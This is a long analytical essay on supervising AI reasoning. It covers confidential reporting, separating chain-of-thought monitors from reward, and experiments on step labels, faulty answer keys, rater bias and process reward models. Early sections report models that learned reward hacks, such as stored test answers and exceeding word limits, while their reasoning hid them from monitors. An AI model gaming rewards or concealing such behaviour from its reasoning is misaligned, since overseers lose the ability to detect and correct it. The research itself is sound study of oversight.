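Aviation has long kept candid reports away from the people who punish. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons with the regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Reading an AI's reasoning without scoring it is a similar policy.

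People can become much more candid under such rules. Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents can't have risen that much, so most of the increase must come from people reporting what they would previously have kept to themselves. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the absence of punishment doesn't explain the whole increase.

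Some firms similarly separate appraisals meant to help employees improve from those that decide their pay. Meyer, Kay and French recommended this in 1965 after a study at General Electric, where criticism in appraisal interviews made employees defensive and did little to improve their work. In 1997, Jawahar and Williams pooled studies of how managers rate their staff and found that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or employee development. A gap that size would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. This is better evidence of how candid managers are than of whether employees admit more when their pay is not at stake. The need to keep the two conversations separate is also disputed. Prince and Lawler found in 1986 that discussing salary in a development review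 did no general harm.

Part of the mechanism behind these arrangements also operates in training. A penalty for admissions discourages them, whether through a pilot's fear or a parameter update, and removing the penalty removes that pressure. Consistent with this, the model in Google's comparison run kept mentioning its hacks when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, though only at a steady rate. Danish controllers had been holding back incidents they could have reported, but there is no similar reason to expect a model to become much more candid when a developer stops scoring its reasoning.

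The separation between monitoring and reward also has to hold in practice. NASA runs the American reporting system because pilots had little reason to trust a regulator with reports of their own mistakes. A developer who never puts the monitor's alarms in the reward might still try ten versions of a training run and keep the one with the fewest alarms. This also selects for reasoning text that raises fewer alarms, though far more weakly than thousands of training updates would. Using the alarms to find and repair faulty tests is safer, much as an airport can use a pilot's report to repaint a confusing taxiway without asking who took the wrong turn.

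### Reasoning that drifts on its own

A pilot who files a report usually knows what went wrong. If training on answers alone can teach a model a habit that never appears in its reasoning, the comparison with aviation no longer holds, because there may be nothing for the model to report.

Yan and Hewitt tested this by training models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model had to judge two replies that people liked equally, and it was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward required the program to fail at least one test and pass at least one. Control models started from the same point and trained with the correct reward, and neither group's reasoning was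 scored.

By the end, the models with the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt explain that the models mainly reason about what the prompt asks for, while training changes what they produce. On the task with a word limit, for instance, the reasoning was mostly about keeping to the limit.

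These rewards were unusually perverse, and training on answers doesn't always have this effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training made reasoning more faithful at first, then stopped helping. The danger is greatest when the reward differs from what the prompt asks for, which is also when developers most need the monitor.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what is actually rewarded. Another model examines a range of attempts and their scores, then describes what the reward seems to favour. Training continues with this description in the prompt, so that the model being trained discusses it in its reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The model still learns the unwanted behaviour, but it does so openly. A description good enough to do this would also show developers what is wrong with the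 reward, and they might do better to fix the reward instead.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the reward the same but changes how the training update uses it. Normally, a model can draw on both the question and its reasoning when it writes the answer, so training can strengthen a direct route from question to answer that bypasses the reasoning. One of the paper's methods blocks that route during the update, so the answer has to rely on the reasoning. This is a little like having a second doctor choose the treatment from the case notes without seeing the patient, since anything missing from the notes can't influence the choice. Another method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning text contribute directly to the parameter changes.

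The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model often followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods they tried made it mention the hints much more often. To check whether the model's answers relied on these mentions, the researchers changed the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning. After ordinary training, the answer depended more on the hint in the prompt, while with most of the new methods it depended at least as much on the hint in the reasoning.

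In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing visible tests. They soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about a third of a hidden set, because many of their programs stored the expected answers. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never revealed this, and one of the four methods did no better. The other three methods made the stored answers visible in the reasoning but did not reduce how often models used them.

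The third experiment is the most encouraging, because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a larger model on ordinary mathematics problems and inserted wrong hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy. The model trained with it followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but when it did, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 90% of the time. In the ordinarily trained model, such mentions became rarer as training went on.

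## How much the evaluator must know about good reasoning

Even a complete and candid chain of thought is useful only to an evaluator who can tell a good step from a bad one. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, bases the choice between supervising behaviour and measuring results on whether managers know which behaviour produces good results and whether they can measure those results. The managers of a tin-can factory know what each worker should be doing, so they can supervise by watching. The owners of a fashion boutique can't specify in advance what a good buyer does, but they can count sales. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, found a similar pattern in shops. Managers were more likely to pay a salary when they could specify the sales work in advance, and relied more on commission when they couldn't.

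Applied to reasoning, the rule looks like this:

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator knows which steps are good | School arithmetic: score steps, answers or both | Formal proof: score the steps |
| Evaluator doesn't know | Medical advice where no treatment is established: score results over many patients | Long-range forecasting: neither score is reliable |

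A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the evaluator has to judge the steps. Medical advice moves up a row in the table once trials have established a treatment. For jobs in the table's last cell, such as work in a research laboratory, Ouchi recommended selecting and socializing people so that they share the organization's values. The nearest equivalent for a model is shaping its character in training, but so far that training generalizes unreliably.

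Evaluators can put a task in the wrong row, as the organizers of the forecasting tournament apparently did with their process score. The right row also depends on who is evaluating. For example, a proof that a specialist can check line by line belongs in the lower row for almost everyone else.

### Labelling 800,000 steps

Competition mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues collected their step labels, is close to the top left of the table. Mathematicians largely agree on what a valid step is, and most of the problems have an answer that a program can check. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

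Labellers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They could therefore reject a true statement because it made too large a leap to verify easily, so the labels depended partly on what the labellers could follow. They saw the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to tie them to one method.

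Most of the solutions the labellers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each contained at least one bad step that the reward model had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

The researchers then compared training on step labels with training on final answers, using 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions. For each question, each reward model picked one of 100 solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time. Choosing the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time.

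The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean test. For a fairer one, Lightman and colleagues had their large reward model, instead of human labellers, mark a single set of solutions for training smaller reward models. Step labels again produced better results. But giving each solution a single label worked noticeably better when the large model judged the whole solution than when a program compared its answer with the key. The large model could reject correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels in the first comparison may therefore have come from the evaluator's ability to recognize bad reasoning rather than from splitting the feedback into steps. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

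### Finding the first wrong step

Labelling becomes much slower as the reasoning gets harder. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts, most with graduate training in mathematics, marked 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Labelling the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours including reviews, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, one person would need more than a hundred years of full-time work to produce 800,000 labels.

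Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to find the first mistake in each solution, or to report that there was none. Their main measure is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of flawed solutions located correctly} + \text{share of sound solutions passed})$$

A judge that passes every solution scores 50% on this test. GPT-5 scored highest, at 70.6%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.4%, and its other published score implies that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first mistake in only about 1% of the flawed ones. On a stricter measure that gives low scores to such lopsided results, one of the best open process reward models scored 78.3 on an older, easier test but only 37.3 on this one.

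Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave the same solutions to four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The four had balanced accuracies of 81% to 86% on the easier question of whether a solution contained any mistake. GPT-5 had scored 90% a year earlier with different instructions. On another test, all four models and a far smaller one trained for checking found the first mistake in 47% to 49% of cases. These scores are so similar that errors in the test's labels may partly explain them.

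Experts disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, closer agreement than any of the 20 models achieved. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judge models that correctly identify a fatal flaw in a university-level proof but still give generous partial credit, where a human expert would treat the proof as broken.

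The location of a mistake can be uncertain. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts a judge as right if it places the mistake anywhere in the result that a paper's author later corrected, and acknowledges that the real mistake may have been elsewhere in that result.

People without special training do worse, particularly at noticing missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story. They asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omitted steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone lowered detection, enough to reduce a 50% chance of noticing an error to about 38%. Models given the same task also struggled to detect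 omissions, which were the most common fault in unaltered model-written explanations.

These people only had to say whether there was an error. It is harder still to follow how the parts of an AI's reasoning depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which parts had actually influenced which others. They were right 29% of the time, just above chance, and a scientific background made no difference.

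### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Much of the feedback that trains chatbots comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one, often without any agreed standard of good reasoning. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (March 2026) applied the choice-blindness trick to such comparisons. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of each person's choices, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice.

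Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Wu used AI models to sort the justifications by content and then checked the results by hand:

| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer on the page, which the person had rejected | 21% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
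| The swap itself | 9% |

In about a fifth of cases, people clearly made up reasons for a choice they had not made. In a third, their reasons still fitted their real choice, and in another third they wrote comments that would suit almost any answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

That 91% of swaps passed without objection confirms that a rater's fluent justification is no evidence of a well-founded rating. The figure is not an error rate for training data, because an ordinary rating platform records the choice when the person clicks, and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. It is more directly worrying that the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin tosses would give 50%.

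To estimate how bad labels affect training, Wu flipped some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Wu simulated these errors rather than taking them from the 50 raters. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, which a developer might overlook. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank quickly, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

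Which labels were wrong also mattered. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly eliminated the gap, while flipping the 30% with the largest difference did little harm. If raters are least reliable on close calls, as seems likely, random flips understate the damage from their errors.

AI judges had a different weakness. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when the user openly argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Some models also depended on seeing their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when its reasoning was still in the conversation and in 52% when only its choice remained.

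Wu studied preferences between whole answers and left step labels to future work. A labeller who rejects "3 × 6 = 18 metres of edging" can point to the mistake, so step labels in mathematics are probably more stable than preferences between whole answers, though labels for the steps of a business plan might not be.

### One useful step among a thousand plausible ones

All these evaluators could read the whole text. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes considers work where most of the relevant knowledge isn't in the text being evaluated. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell.

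Approving good proposals is not enough. The AI in this argument cares only about approval, so it has no reason to make the useful proposal unless the audit can single it out from a thousand or a million similar ones. If one proposal in $N$ is useful, and the auditor always approves it but also approves a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of approved proposals that are useful} = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)f}$$

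Suppose only one of a thousand proposals is useful, and an auditor approves it along with 5% of the useless ones. About 51 proposals get through. For half of the approved proposals to be useful, the auditor could approve only 0.1% of the useless ones. Byrnes thinks an audit this good would require redoing much of the project.

Lightman and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. Early in their project, labellers judged alternative next steps, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable and correct but made very little progress. The researchers switched to showing labellers complete solutions.

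Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagines an AI that asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure, only whether a person would be. *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that search for information before answering, offers some evidence that usefulness is harder to judge than correctness. It compares labels from the model that marked its training steps with labels from a stronger model. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for whether a piece of reasoning added useful information, though the last figure comes from a small part of the sample.

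One reply is that a language model's first suggestions are usually sensible, because it has read a great deal of engineers' writing. A real auditor therefore doesn't face a thousand proposals picked at random, and may only have to choose among a few. Training the model strongly on auditors' approval could weaken that advantage by favouring other qualities that auditors like.

Another reply is that AI can help auditors. The boss has no time to read the whole history of the aeroplane project, but an AI assistant could read it in minutes. Byrnes accepts that thorough, AI-assisted audits reduce the problem but doubts that they remove it.

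Recent experience in mathematics supports both halves of that view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that checks proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof. So AI help can catch mistakes that a careful review missed, but several AI reviews can also miss the same error. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that, in a competition on research-level number theory, an AI-assisted pipeline agreed with human verdicts on ordinary written proofs no more often overall and wrongly rejected more of them.

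A proof contains most of what a checker needs. But the reasons for a practical action, such as emailing a bolt supplier, may be scattered over months of work, and an auditor who relies on an assistant's summary of them has to trust the assistant.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Measuring results also takes knowledge, because somebody has to know the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. A program can check each answer, so the set appears to belong with school arithmetic in the left-hand column.

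OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers were all right once the experts had corrected these errors.

With only 50 problems, the researchers could investigate each disagreement. A training run with thousands of questions would have withheld the reward from correct solutions that the answer key marked wrong, and repeated training could teach a model to reproduce the key's mistakes. Investigating disagreements also can't reveal a problem on which the expert and the model made the same mistake.

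Faulty answer keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on six well-known sets of problems. On the three sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

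On a harder set written by experts, corrections raised the model's score from 47% to 79%, though the corrected set kept only 116 of the original 202 questions. In this set and the three drawn from exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed at every attempt, so they could not have found wrong answers that were marked right because of a faulty answer key.

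One encouraging part of Chandra and colleagues' experience is that when a disagreement made the experts look again, they recognized errors they had missed while working alone. Evaluators may therefore be able to check a model that solves a problem better than they can. But this requires a definite answer to disagree about. If the model had proposed an unusual research direction instead, the experts might have marked it down and never learned that they were wrong.

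### Proof checkers

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. It tests whether each step follows logically from what came before, which doesn't require the insight that led the author to that step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof that passes without unproved assumptions is wrong only if the checker is. Models sometimes add assumptions they haven't proved, but Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on. Lean checks every step but gives a single pass or fail for the whole proof, so developers can use that result in training the same way they use whether a final answer is correct.

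Lean checks only the claim as written. For the 3-by-6 flower bed, it would accept a proof that the perimeter equals 3 × 6, because both are 18. It would reject the general claim that any rectangle's perimeter is its length times its width. If someone submitted only the narrow claim, the check would not show that the method fails for other beds.

Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are not rare. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automatic check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

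Lean can also do some of the labelling of steps written in ordinary language. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs with a Lean version of each sentence, without showing the models whether Lean accepted it. They labelled the steps before the first failure correct and all the others incorrect, and a second model helped filter out failures caused only by the Lean code. This gave them 152,000 labels on 10,634 proofs without human labellers.

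They then trained two copies of a small model to check reasoning, one on these Lean labels and the other on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. The copy trained on the Lean labels did better on four of five tests. On the olympiad-level solutions of Pandit and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 73%, against 63% for the other copy. The copy trained on human labels did better on the fifth test, which consists mostly of problems with a single final answer, like those the labellers had worked on.

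The Lean labels are also stricter than a mathematician's judgment would be. A sound sentence can fail because the model wrote poor code for it, and the filter does not catch every such case. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps that the method classed as mathematical errors, it considered 26 correct and justified.

Outside mathematics and parts of programming, people can rarely state the whole question formally. The proof checker Lean could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and the usual rule for the drug, but a doctor would still have to decide whether that rule suits the patient.

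## Judging the steps when the result is known

Evaluators often know how a piece of work turned out before they judge how someone did it. Hospital reviewers know whether the patient recovered, and a labeller may have the correct answer next to the solution they are judging. This knowledge can cause two biases. Outcome bias means rating the same decision, made with the same information, differently depending on how it turned out. Hindsight bias means believing after the fact that the result was more foreseeable than it was.

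### A bypass operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Ratings ran from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

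Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The design probably understated the effect, because every student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Afterwards the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but had still rated the successes higher. So had all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

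The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, so another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings when he took the $200. People rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

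In another experiment, the researchers made the loser the better decision maker. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing card decks for them both, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red. When the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

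*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Unlike the original students, most of these people thought the outcome should count, so they were at least following their own standard. Only 44 thought it shouldn't, and they also rated the successes higher, by 0.75 points. Nobody rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the results don't show how much of the gap was undeserved credit and how much was undeserved blame.

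The bias may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems.

### A war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave 100 students a short account of a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group of 20 read it without an ending. The other four groups each read a different ending, presented as the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Across 24 comparisons using four different stories,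 reading an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. A labeller who knows an answer is wrong might similarly notice different steps from one who knows it is right.

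Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction did little.

Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the effect again with 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 Brazilians, apart from a small effect when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed attempt, from 2024. The evidence from the bypass case is therefore stronger than the evidence from the Gurkha war.

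### When the result is evidence

Under Baron and Hershey's test, an evaluator can reasonably use a result to judge a decision if the decision maker knew something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose 8% of a careful doctor's patients die and 16% of a careless doctor's. After a death, a reviewer who has no case notes and thinks the two kinds of doctor equally likely should put the chance that the doctor was careless at two thirds. If complete notes show that the doctor was careful, the death is no further evidence of carelessness.

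Results are also useful for the next decision. If more patients die than the 8% figure predicts, doctors should revise the figure, but not their opinion of a colleague who relied on it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which hindsight bias occurred alongside better estimates for new items. The same learning apparently distorted people's memory of their old judgments and improved their new ones.

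In mathematics, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a death in hospital, because luck can't turn sound steps into a wrong answer. If the answer key is right, at least one step is wrong. But the answer doesn't identify the step. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake spoils the answer. Then

$$P(\text{step 3 is wrong} \mid \text{the answer is wrong}) = \frac{0.05}{1-0.95^{10}} \approx 0.12$$

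A labeller who can't follow step 3 is right to become more suspicious of it, but one who has checked it completely has no reason to change its mark.

Lightman and colleagues' labellers used the correct answer legitimately when it alerted them to their own misunderstandings, but it could also have made them lenient towards a mistake that happened to lead to the right result. A judge model with the reference answer in its prompt could have learned this leniency from human writing. It could also compare the solution's final answer with the reference and mark the steps to match, without checking them. For both human labellers and judge models, the answer's influence is a risk that developers can test for, but it is certain when a formula computes step labels from results.

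### Scoring a step by how its continuations end

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers to grade-school word problems got about as many answers right as models trained on steps, but the answer-trained models more often used wrong steps to reach right answers. Reducing these errors in the steps required feedback on the steps, or a reward model whose scores resembled such feedback.

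Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to compute them. The usual method takes a solution up to a certain step and has a model finish it several times. The step's score is the share of endings that reach the correct answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{continuations that end in the correct answer}}{\text{all continuations from this step}}$$

Suppose the first step in the flower bed problem mistakenly computes the area of the 4-by-6 bed: "The edging must be 4 × 6 = 24 metres long." In six of eight continuations, the model corrects the length to 20 metres, the bed's perimeter, and reaches the right total of 45 dollars. In a very hard competition problem, only one of eight continuations may succeed after a sound first step, because the model usually goes wrong later.

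| Step | Correct endings | Label if at least half must succeed | Label if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but easy to recover from | 6 of 8 | Correct | Correct |
| Sound, in a hard problem | 1 of 8 | Wrong | Correct |

The stricter rule gets both steps wrong. The lenient rule accepts the sound step here, but only by luck. If each of the eight continuations has a one-in-eight chance of success, all of them fail 34% of the time, and the rule then rejects the step.

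The score measures how promising a position is for this particular model, which helps in choosing which of several attempts to continue. But as a measure of a step's soundness, it builds outcome bias into the label, because it credits or blames the step for what happens afterwards. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the score depends on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model would recover from more false steps and finish more hard problems, so the same step could get a different label.

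ProcessBench, a test of whether a judge can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, makes the cost visible. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge locates the first mistake and $b$ is the percentage of sound solutions it passes. A judge that passes everything scores 0. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list two step checkers built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on human step labels scored 56.5, and the one trained on labels from continuations scored 28.9. They had learned from different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

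### As strong as the weakest link

In June 2026, Jia, Fang and colleagues proposed a way to learn from final answers without any continuations. They assume that a solution is right only if every step is right, so one bad step is enough to make it wrong. Their checker reads a solution and estimates, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that a mistake has already occurred. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

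$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares $\hat p$ with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights $w_t$ are larger where the estimates are higher, and a smaller $\alpha$ strengthens this effect. If the estimates after three steps are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.63. The formula gives 0.75 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

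Using only the highest estimate failed when the researchers tried it, although it seems to fit the weakest-link idea better. The checker learned to give an informative value only after the last step, when it had the whole solution as input, so it was judging answers rather than individual steps. Spreading some weight over every step prevented this.

The method scored 37.6 and 40.2 on ProcessBench with two base models. The best of five rival methods trained on the same solutions scored 30.9 and 38.1. These scores are modest, and Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that checkers trained on human step labels remain better.

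One likely reason is that the weakest-link assumption fails for the solutions Uesato and colleagues worried about. For the 3-by-6 flower bed, where the mistaken method gives the right answer, training treats every step as sound, including "3 × 6 = 18 metres" of edging. A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers reduced human step labels to a single label for whether each solution contained any mistake, so a right answer could no longer hide faulty reasoning. With the best setting of $\alpha$, the checker came close to one trained on all the step labels. So a checker can learn a lot about where mistakes are from one label per solution, provided the label describes the reasoning and not just the answer.

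### Learning to check steps by predicting the verdict

Fan and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, uses final answers differently. In TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a model judges a solution it didn't write. It writes out its reasoning, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct without seeing the correct answer. The model's reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

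The method works because checking the steps helps the judge predict whether the answer is correct. In one example, a solution claimed that zero raised to an enormous power equals 1, because any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1. An untrained judge noticed that the solution had reversed the rule and concluded that the answer was wrong. Training makes this kind of checking more likely because checking leads to correct predictions more often than guessing does.

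A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. Claude-4.7-Opus and GPT-5.4-Instruct, which had no special training for the task, scored about 79, and o1-mini scored 87.9. The fairest comparison with other methods uses a sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| How the model became a step checker | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| No training, only a request to judge | 63.8 |
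| Labels from continuations, with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| 197,000 final-answer labels, better of two older methods | 45.3 |
| TIPS, 3,200 final-answer labels | 77.7 |

Training raised the model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 when it gave just its marks and its prediction. Becoming better at mathematics doesn't explain the gain, because training the same model to solve problems left its score at 62.8. Two annotators with PhD-level training read the sister model's verdicts on 60 solutions and found that it had located the first mistake correctly in 47, and had also explained the mistake correctly in 38 of those.

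Fan and colleagues give a mathematical account of when this should work:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much the judge's written reasoning $Z$ reveals about which steps are sound, $Y$, beyond what the model's first reading $R$ contains. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict $D$ before the judge reasons. The next term is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the last is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which steps were sound.

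Suppose a solution initially seems as likely to be right as wrong, so the first term is one bit. If the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is right, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. But if the correct answer is in the judge's prompt, the judge can compare answers immediately and could earn every reward without checking any steps. The first term then falls to about zero, and the formula no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

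TIPS is therefore a strong argument against a blanket rule that keeps results away from evaluation, since that rule would have removed the only feedback this judge received. The result did no harm because it arrived after the judge had given its verdict, and because it was used to grade the judge, not the steps. Forecasters learn in a similar way when they give a probability first and find out later what happened. TIPS also handles lucky answers better than the weakest-link method does. A judge can mark "3 × 6 = 18 metres" wrong, predict that the total is right and still get the full reward, although it gets nothing extra for catching the mistake.

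The method has limits that follow from the formula. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became steadily better at predicting verdicts, but its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. Gains were also smaller on tasks in which an AI agent searches for information or uses tools, where the 4-billion-parameter model's success at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because of something it didn't do, in which case no visible step is clearly wrong. A high score on ProcessBench also may not carry over to harder mathematics. Another good checker did much worse on the olympiad-level solutions from Pandit and colleagues.

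### Judging first, hiding the result or splitting the job

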